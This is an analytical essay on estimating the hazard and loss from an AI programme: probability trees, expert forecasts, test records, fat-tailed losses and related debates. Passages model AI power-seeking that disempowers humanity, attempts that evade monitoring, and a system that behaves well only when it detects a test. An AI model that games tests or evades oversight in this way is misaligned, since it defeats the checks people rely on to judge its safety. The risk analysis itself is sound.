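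Bands are easier to defend than single values when evidence is thin, but they give a valuer a wide range of answers. If the example programme's hazard is between 0.1 and 1 percent a year, the break-even loss could be anywhere from $3.6tn to $337bn.

The method's rules for combining estimates also suit a safety screen better than a valuation. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the team keeps the highest well-justified estimate. This guards against complacency, but calculating an expected value requires the average. When several scenarios concern the same part of the system, the summary gives the highest risk level among them, which can hide their combined risk. If ten independent scenarios each have a 0.5 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 4.9 percent.

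### Two trees for loss of control

SaferAI's method compares a world with AI to a baseline without it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no such baseline exists for loss of control, in which people cannot stop an AI system from acting against their wishes. Earlier writers built trees for this case from argument alone.

In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. The catastrophe requires four conditions, joined by an AND gate: such an AI is physically possible, somebody builds it, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and its actions are unsafe. The second condition has an OR gate beneath it, because people might build the AI directly or build a simpler one that improves itself. The fourth has another AND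 gate, because the AI's goals must be unsafe and nothing must deter it from pursuing them. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on this tree. They explain how expert judgement could supply them, and warn that averaging experts' estimates can hide disagreements about basic assumptions.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and thereby destroy its long-term potential. It splits the scenario into six premises.

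| Premise | Probability, given the ones before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
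| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1tn of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5 percent and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to several premises can produce a shift of that size. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a total of 12 percent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8 percent.

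The fourth row may be more useful for a valuation than the last row. It gives a 13.5 percent chance of more than $1tn in damage, whether or not a greater catastrophe follows. Both figures cover every AI developer in the world over almost fifty years, so neither can serve as h. A valuer would still have to decide how much of the risk one programme adds.

### Steps that share a cause

Trees give wrong totals when the analyst treats connected steps as independent. In the example tree, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the system is much more capable than its tests suggest. If it is, monitoring misses 45 percent of attempts, and 70 percent of those take effect. If it isn't, the figures are 5 and 10 percent. The averages are 25 and 40 percent, as in the tree. Multiplying them gives a 10 percent chance that an attempt is missed and takes effect, but the correct figure is 16 percent, because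 both steps depend on how capable the system is.

But an attempt that gets past monitoring probably came from the more capable kind of system. Once monitoring has failed, the chance that the system is the more capable kind rises from 50 to 90 percent. The third step should therefore use 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10, or 64 percent, instead of 40. This raises the hazard from 1 to 1.6 percent and puts the break-even loss at about $201bn.

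At an AND gate, where every safeguard must fail, a shared cause usually makes failure more likely than the product of the individual probabilities, because whatever defeats one safeguard tends to defeat the next. At an OR gate, where any one route is enough for failure, a weakness that opens two routes makes them overlap, so treating them as independent overstates the total probability.

A Bayesian network represents shared causes in a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the example, hidden capability would have arrows to both the second and third steps. New evidence, such as a benchmark score or a failed test of the monitoring, changes the probability of hidden capability and of everything that depends on it.

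Because of this flexibility, an event with ten direct causes, each either present or absent, needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues say that the computing burden and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts limit such networks.

SaferAI combines its estimates in Bayesian networks but simplifies them heavily. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded and that the AI had reached a stated benchmark level. Several steps depend on the same benchmark level, so it captures part of what they have in common. The method still leaves out some links, such as the effect that better odds of success should have on the number of attackers. Even so, Murray and colleagues account for dependencies between events more than most researchers do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds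 that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook them.

### Missing branches

A probability tree counts only the routes to failure that somebody thought to draw, so leaving one out always makes the total too low. The stolen-model route raised the example programme's hazard by half, and the remaining arithmetic would not have shown an analyst that it was missing.

The standard way to account for routes to failure that are missing from the tree is to add a leak term, an extra probability that covers all of them. Murray and colleagues recognise the need for one but set it to zero to keep the method simple. An industry with a long accident record can estimate the leak term by checking how many past accidents followed routes that its trees had missed, but AI developers can't do this yet.

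SaferAI's choice of scenarios may add to the problem, since it favours attacks that have been common in the past. Murray and colleagues defend this choice by saying that their estimates cover only the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the total. That defence is weaker for the example programme, which doesn't start earning until year 2 and could run until year 6.

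### Do long chains push the total too low?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The multiple stage fallacy* that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to get a result that is far too low. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and put the overall chance at 2 percent, which works out at about 52 percent a stage.

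Part of the trouble is that forecasters fail to update between steps. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that a forecaster judging a late stage must imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 at the later stages, although a candidate who had got that far would have been much stronger. Setting the example programme's third step at 40 percent instead of 64 was the same error.

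Reluctance to give high probabilities has a similar effect. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implies roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention if he did. Forecasters who have learned to fear overconfidence may hesitate to give figures this high. If an analyst never goes above 80 percent, the estimate for a chain of ten steps can't exceed 11 percent, even if each step's true probability is 95 percent and the chain's is about 60 percent.

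The obvious reply is that the product rule is correct. If the failure requires every step, and each probability is correct given the earlier steps, the total is correct too. The "fallacy" is a warning about the estimates people tend to put into the formula, so it is no reason to reject a long chain without finding a bad estimate in it.

Carlsmith accepts part of this criticism of his argument, agreeing that people may struggle to update on earlier premises and that adding premises tends to lower the answer. He also treats his total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he points out that forecasting the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen, so showing that his method is biased doesn't show that these alternatives are better.

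Carlsmith also gives reasons why his total might be too high. He thinks that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and that he and the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. The critics explain how his total could be too low, but we can't tell from their argument whether it is.

Chains can also make failure look too likely if the analyst lists what must go right for the programme to stay safe. If ten things must go right and a cautious analyst gives each a 90 percent chance, the chance of safety is 35 percent and the chance of failure is 65 percent. A long list of routes to failure under an OR gate has a similar effect. If nobody will assign less than 1 percent to any route, ten independent routes give a total failure chance of at least 9.6 percent.

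The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the analyst frames the tree, so an analyst can check an estimate by building one tree for failure and another for safety. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100 percent, at least one is wrong, although the mismatch doesn't show which. Carlsmith restated his argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

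## How far can the probabilities be trusted?

The example tree gave a hazard of 1 percent a year only because its inputs were invented to give that result. For a real programme, the inputs would have to come from the system's record, surveys and forecasts, or the judgement of whoever builds the tree. There is some evidence on how reliable each source is.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

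(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is therefore about 1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, 300 clean trials in a row would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

For a yearly hazard, each trial is a year of operation. The example programme would need about 300 years without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 percent, but it plans to run for only five. After five years without a failure, the bound would still be 45 percent. This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3 ÷ n works only when n is large.

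Developers can collect trials faster by counting tasks instead of years. If a system will handle m tasks a year and has passed n test tasks, the upper bound on its yearly hazard is roughly 3m ÷ n. A system that will handle a billion tasks a year would have to pass 300 billion tests to lower the bound to 1 percent. Those tests would also have to be independent and resemble real use. A thousand copies of one model given the same request tend to make the same mistake, so they count for little more than one trial.

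The rule also assumes that every trial involves the same system, but each new AI model begins with no record. An analyst could treat whole models as the trials. If 20 successive models had caused no catastrophe, the upper bound on the next model's chance of causing one would be about 14 percent. That bound holds only if the next model resembles a random draw from the same group, but its developers are trying to make it more capable than any of the others. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

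Testing is also less informative if the system can recognise a test. Suppose a valuer starts with an 80 percent chance that the system is safe, a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous and will show it in testing, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous but behaves well whenever it detects a test. A dangerous system of either kind has a hazard of 10 percent a year in use, so the average hazard is 2 percent a year. A long run of clean tests rules out the openly dangerous system, which raises the chance of the hidden kind from 10 to 11 percent and lowers the average hazard to 1.1 percent a year. More tests of the same sort won't lower it further, although 3 ÷ n will keep falling towards zero.

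### What people have estimated

Without a usable record, a valuer has to rely on judgement, and many people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. The most elaborate comparison of specialists with trained forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results for AI in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

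The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it surveyed the panel about disasters of different sizes and about slow and rapid AI progress, and it summarises the survey in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

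Senior people at AI companies have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted on 9 September 2026 that there is a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was speaking for himself, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he considers the risk from today's models low. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

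| Who, and when | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2022 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| AI specialists, tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | 1% (median) |
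| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2050 | 5% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei, reported September 2026 | A "catastrophic outcome" | None | 10–25% |

Much of the spread arises because people were estimating different things. Amodei's catastrophic outcome need not kill everyone and has no date, so his range can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure. The 62 percent covers events as small as a single accident that kills 50 people. Even panels asked about similar events can disagree widely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of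 risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and the experts put its probability above 10 percent in 18 of the categories. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85 percent. The LEAP medians imply only about 16 percent by 2031, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count. The MIT categories surely overlap, and the MIT definition includes harms to democracy that LEAP's leaves out, but those differences may not explain such a wide gap.

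Wording affects estimates even when the event is the same. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general gave a median of 5 percent. Others, asked about the same outcome arising from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent, although that is only one of the ways it could happen. The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect among college graduates. When they asked for a percentage, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. When they gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million. Specialists and superforecasters have thought more about such numbers and are probably less easily swayed, but nobody ran the same check on them.

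### Can a forecaster's record settle the disagreement?

The specialists' median in the tournament is eight times the superforecasters'. One way to choose between them is to compare how well each group predicted nearer events. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The specialists predicted AI progress better, though both groups underestimated it. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither specialists nor superforecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

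The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's short-term forecasting accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Good short-term forecasters were about as worried about extinction as bad ones, so this evidence gives a valuer no reason to prefer 3 percent to 0.38 percent.

These figures also don't measure the hazard of a particular programme. Spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, LEAP's 62 percent comes to about 4 percent a year for the whole world, and no survey asked how much of that risk any one programme contributes. If the example programme accounted for all of it, the break-even loss would be $64bn, so the programme would not be worth running if a failure caused a $100bn loss. If it accounted for a tenth, the break-even loss would be about $880bn.

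The surveys are more useful for comparisons. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 would be five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and a board could apply that ratio to its own estimate without trusting either percentage. But the ratio still depends on the scenarios' assumptions, and *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* points out that the slow scenario includes disputed advances, such as in what household robots will be able to do by 2030.

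### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nuclear engineers have had fifty years to compare their estimates of accident probabilities with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review later concluded that the study greatly understated its margins of error, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. In March that year, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

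The Three Mile Island accident is weaker evidence against the study than it seems. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts in that time is about 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. The study had also identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important routes to a melt, and both played a part in the accident.

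The worldwide record fits less well. At the same rate, we would expect one core melt in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Over that period there have been at least three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which destroyed five reactors. If accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent. The study did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design, so that accident should not count fully against it. Fukushima is more troubling, because a single tsunami cut the power to several reactors and three of them melted. An analyst who treated their failures as independent would have considered this practically impossible.

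NASA's early risk estimates for the Space Shuttle were much less accurate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 135 flights would have been about 0.14 percent.

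The space shuttle's clean record before Challenger did not support the managers' estimate of the risk. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and after 24 successes the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure per flight was still about 12 percent. NASA later reconstructed the risks with the help of flight data and put them at about 1 in 10 for the earliest missions and about 1 in 90 for the last.

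The reactor estimate was wrong by a factor of perhaps three to five, and the managers' estimate by a factor of about 1,500. The reactor analysts had built trees from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, whereas the managers relied largely on confidence in the machine. An AI developer can build a tree too, but it has no comparable failure rates to put in it, so its estimate will probably be less accurate than the reactor analysts' was.

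### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A very low estimate deserves particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

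Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the reader's total is about a thousand times the report's figure and hardly depends on the report's own calculation.

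Serious flaws are at least as common as this example assumes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. As a guide to how often people make calculation errors, they use hospital records, where staff get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, they suggest multiplying the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct.

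Suppose the developer of the example programme produces a careful analysis that puts the hazard at 0.01 percent a year, which would allow a loss of up to $36.4tn. The board thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the hazard is 2 percent a year.

Average hazard = 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.209%

The break-even loss falls to about $1.8tn, and nearly all of the remaining hazard comes from the possibility of error. If the analysis had put the hazard at 1 percent, the same doubt would have raised it only to 1.1 percent.

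When a risk estimate is in the middle of the range, the true risk could as easily be lower as higher. But an estimate of 0.01 percent can be too high by at most 0.01 percentage points and too low by almost 100, so allowing for error raises the average. For the same reason, allowing for error would lower an estimate of 99.99 percent.

Another objection is that some doubt always remains because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues agree, but answer that independent arguments can reduce it. If a second team reached 0.01 percent by an independent argument, also with a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, the chance that both were badly wrong would be 1 percent. The average hazard would drop to 0.03 percent and the break-even loss would recover to about $12.5tn. Two AI safety analyses that relied on the same test results would reassure much less, since a system that had recognised the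 tests would have misled both teams.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Those judgements varied widely in the tournament, where the upper quartile of the AI specialists' estimates was at least a hundred times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates.

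They argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust these forecasts, because a forecaster could habitually overstate rare risks and still score well. They imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ on only 1 percent of events, and by at most one percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster for the probability given to what happened, the average gap is of the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Chance variation in the average after N forecasts is about √(0.1 ÷ N), so it takes around a hundred million forecasts for the gap to stand out. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes around a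 trillion.

This is a strong argument against trusting a forecaster's 1 percent because the forecaster has predicted elections well, but it doesn't show that 1 percent is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons for thinking so. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to choose a higher number. They set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI development carry the burden of proof. In a valuation the burden may fall differently, because the people a programme would put at risk could ask its developer to justify a low figure.

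They object to governments imposing burdens on people for reasons that nobody can explain to those affected. They don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of them in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

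*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that avoiding numbers is worse than using them, because officials then use words such as "negligible", which different people interpret very differently. It also cites forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers and politicians contradicted one another, the Metaculus community's probability rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can forecast an event with few close precedents, but the invasion was never a remote possibility and its outcome was known within weeks.

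The reply is more persuasive on how estimates should change. In its example, one person puts the extinction risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day, which the first person had thought 1 percent likely and the second 80 percent. The first should now be much more worried, and the second hardly more worried than before. The reply has the first person move to 1 in 1,000, which is too high. Evidence can multiply a probability by at most one divided by the chance previously given to that evidence, here 100, so the limit is 1 in 10,000. Even so, people who commit to such numbers in advance will find out from early warnings whose picture of AI was better, long before any catastrophe.

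*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to rough expert assessments when a decision has to be made and doing nothing is itself one of the options. The engineers who opposed the launch of Challenger also had no large trials and had to work from such assessments. A board that funds the example programme but declines to discuss h is still acting as if the expected harm were below about $3.5bn in each earning year. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism gives the board good reason to distrust any exact value of h, but the board still has to decide whether to fund the programme.

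### What remains unsettled about validation

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the findings of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risk. The participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and developers and governments have documented near misses poorly. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat its purpose. The experts did not settle what standard of proof would be enough in the meantime.

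Analysts can partly check the probabilities. They can vary each input to see how far the result moves, and check whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model that passes is less vulnerable to a single bad input, though it could still be consistently wrong. Controlled trials can test individual steps. In one kind, researchers give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much better they do at a set task, and compare the improvement with the figure in the risk model. Such a trial could correct one branch of the risk model without showing whether other branches are missing.

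Several participants thought many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a small selection of scenarios. A lower bound can rule a programme out if it is already above the break-even level of risk, but it can't show that a programme is safe enough to fund.

Participants agreed more on using several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but still show that the same safeguard reduces it most, which may be all a developer needs when choosing between safeguards. How to combine the models' results when their totals differ and how often to revise the models are still open questions, although most participants preferred to revise them when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, as well as on fixed dates.

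## How large could the loss be, and what if it has no upper bound?

A valuer who knew h exactly would still need L, the cost of a failure. Estimates of L based on the available guides (past accidents, official values for human life and legal definitions of catastrophe) range from under $1bn to tens of thousands of trillions of dollars. If losses from AI follow the same pattern as losses from nuclear accidents, even the average loss depends on the largest loss the valuer is prepared to consider.

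### What accidents have cost

Software errors have so far cost less than the largest industrial disasters. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American broker Knight Capital about $460m in under an hour. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the insurer Parametrix put the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4bn. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP around $65bn. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an expected cost of $170bn for the Fukushima nuclear disaster. If an AI failure cost as much as Fukushima, the example programme would be worth $3.4bn at a hazard of 1 percent a year.

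Direct damage may be only a small part of the total loss. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of insuring AI systems that act on their own, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP. That could happen if the catastrophe set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the same 1 percent hazard, the programme is worth +$4.8bn if L is $100bn and −$54bn if L is $3tn, so the decision depends on how much of the indirect loss the valuer counts.

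Past AI incidents are a poor guide to the worst case. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They also note that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers, so a single defect could cause losses at many businesses at once.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes pricing imagined events as well. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and independent underwriters would give each a probability and a cost. A valuer would then have a separate L for each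 scenario, but still couldn't price a disaster that nobody has imagined.

### What a death costs

Governments put a price on deaths using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. This figure measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not what a particular person's life is worth or what that person would pay to avoid certain death.

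US federal agencies generally value a statistical life at $10m, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed the economist Charles Jones for Stanford's business school. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, used $6m, the low end of the range it found among US agencies.

At $10m each, a thousand deaths add $10bn to L, a million add $10tn, and the deaths of all eight billion people would add $80,000tn. Critics of this calculation point out that nobody could pay such a sum. American output is about $86,000 a person a year, so $10m for every American equals roughly 116 years of the country's output. Most of the world is poorer and would pay less for the same reduction in risk, so the valuer must either apply an American figure to people who couldn't afford it or price their lives lower.

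Others think the total could be too low because it counts only people now alive. The end of civilisation would also deprive future generations of their lives. Martin Weitzman, an economist who worked on climate catastrophe, thought the value of civilisation per person was presumably much higher than the value of one statistical life. He expected any estimate of it to be accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

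The objection that nobody could pay is weaker when the probability is small. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies comes to $10 a person, or $80bn in total, which people in rich countries could easily pay. The expected harm, h × L, can therefore be a meaningful sum even when L alone is not. But the calculation treats this risk as equivalent to 8,000 separate deaths, and someone who cares about humanity's survival need not accept that.

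### Why one accident can outweigh the rest

California's SB 53 offers a lower limit for catastrophic losses, which it sets at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage. The law's text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the harm to come from a single incident in which an advanced model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The threshold was a political choice, and an earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, set it at 100 people. At $10m a death, 100 deaths would equal the $1bn property threshold, but 50 deaths come to only $500m.

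Suppose, then, that a safety failure costs at least $1bn. For accidents of many kinds, a power law describes how quickly larger losses become rarer:

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss and α is the tail exponent. A lower α means a fatter tail. With m at $1bn and α at 0.7, a failure has a 20 percent chance of costing more than $10bn, a 4 percent chance of exceeding $100bn and a 0.8 percent chance of exceeding $1tn. A loss ten times as large is only five times as rare, so each tenfold band adds about twice as much to the average as the band below it.

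The average therefore keeps growing for as long as the valuer keeps adding bands. If c is the largest loss the valuer allows, the average is

[α ÷ (1 − α)] × (c¹⁻ᵅ − m¹⁻ᵅ) ÷ (m⁻ᵅ − c⁻ᵅ)

The table applies this to the example programme.

| Largest loss allowed | Average loss ($bn) | Expected NPV at 1% hazard ($bn) | Expected NPV at 5% hazard ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | 16 | +6.5 | +2.7 |
| $10tn | 35 | +6.2 | +1.0 |
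| $100tn | 71 | +5.4 | −2.5 |
| $1,000tn | 145 | +3.9 | −9.4 |
| $80,000tn (everyone dies, at $10m each) | 546 | −4.2 | −47.3 |

The rows differ only in the cap, which is a guess. At a 5 percent hazard, the decision changes at a cap somewhere between $10tn and $100tn. The formula leaves out losses above the cap. If the valuer counts them as equal to the cap, as an insurer with a policy limit would, the average loss is $24bn for a $1tn cap and $208bn for a $1,000tn cap.

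Without a cap on losses, the average loss is infinite when α is 1 or less, and so is expected shortfall, the average of the worst cases. When α is above 1, each larger band of losses adds less to the average, and the average is finite. At α = 1.2, for example, it is $6bn.

Many real losses seem to have exponents below 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. They accept that no real loss is infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money. An infinite-mean model can still fit the data better, because the average loss in such data doesn't settle as the record grows. They warn that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results. The estimates are also uncertain. For losses from errors and fraud at banks, six of eight lines of business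 had estimated exponents below 1, but only two were clearly below it.

Wheatley and colleagues assembled 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the damage. For accidents since 1980, they estimated a power-law exponent for damage of about 0.55. They put the average yearly loss worldwide at about $1.5bn if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and at $5.5bn if the worst possible accident is ten times larger.

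They also found that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 while the tail became fatter. Better safety may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing the largest ones. An AI developer could likewise be wrong to treat a fall in minor incidents as evidence about L. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that engineers' own analyses understated the frequency of nuclear accidents costing over $1bn by a factor of about a hundred, a much larger error than the Reactor Safety Study made on core melts.

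Nobody has measured a tail exponent for AI catastrophes. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) gives a model in which losses stay at zero until the system crosses a critical threshold, then jump, possibly without limit. This is a reason to consider fat tails, but the jump is an assumption with no loss data behind it. The exponent of 0.7 comes from other industries, and replacing it with the nuclear figure of 0.55 raises the average loss from $145bn to $612bn when losses are capped at $1,000tn.

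### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached an infinite result without assuming a power law. His "dismal theorem" concerns society's future consumption, C, after climate damage, as a fraction of today's. It works in five steps:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little. In the usual formula its value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when consumption is 1 percent of today's.
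2. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose average and spread are known. Deep falls are then so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit is finite.
3. In reality nobody knows the spread. People must estimate it from a limited number of observations, so they have to average over every spread that the data still allow, including very large ones.
4. The averaged curve has fatter tails than a bell curve. After ten observations, the chance of a fall ten times the estimated spread is about 1 in 1.3 million. With a known spread it would be about 1 in 10²³.
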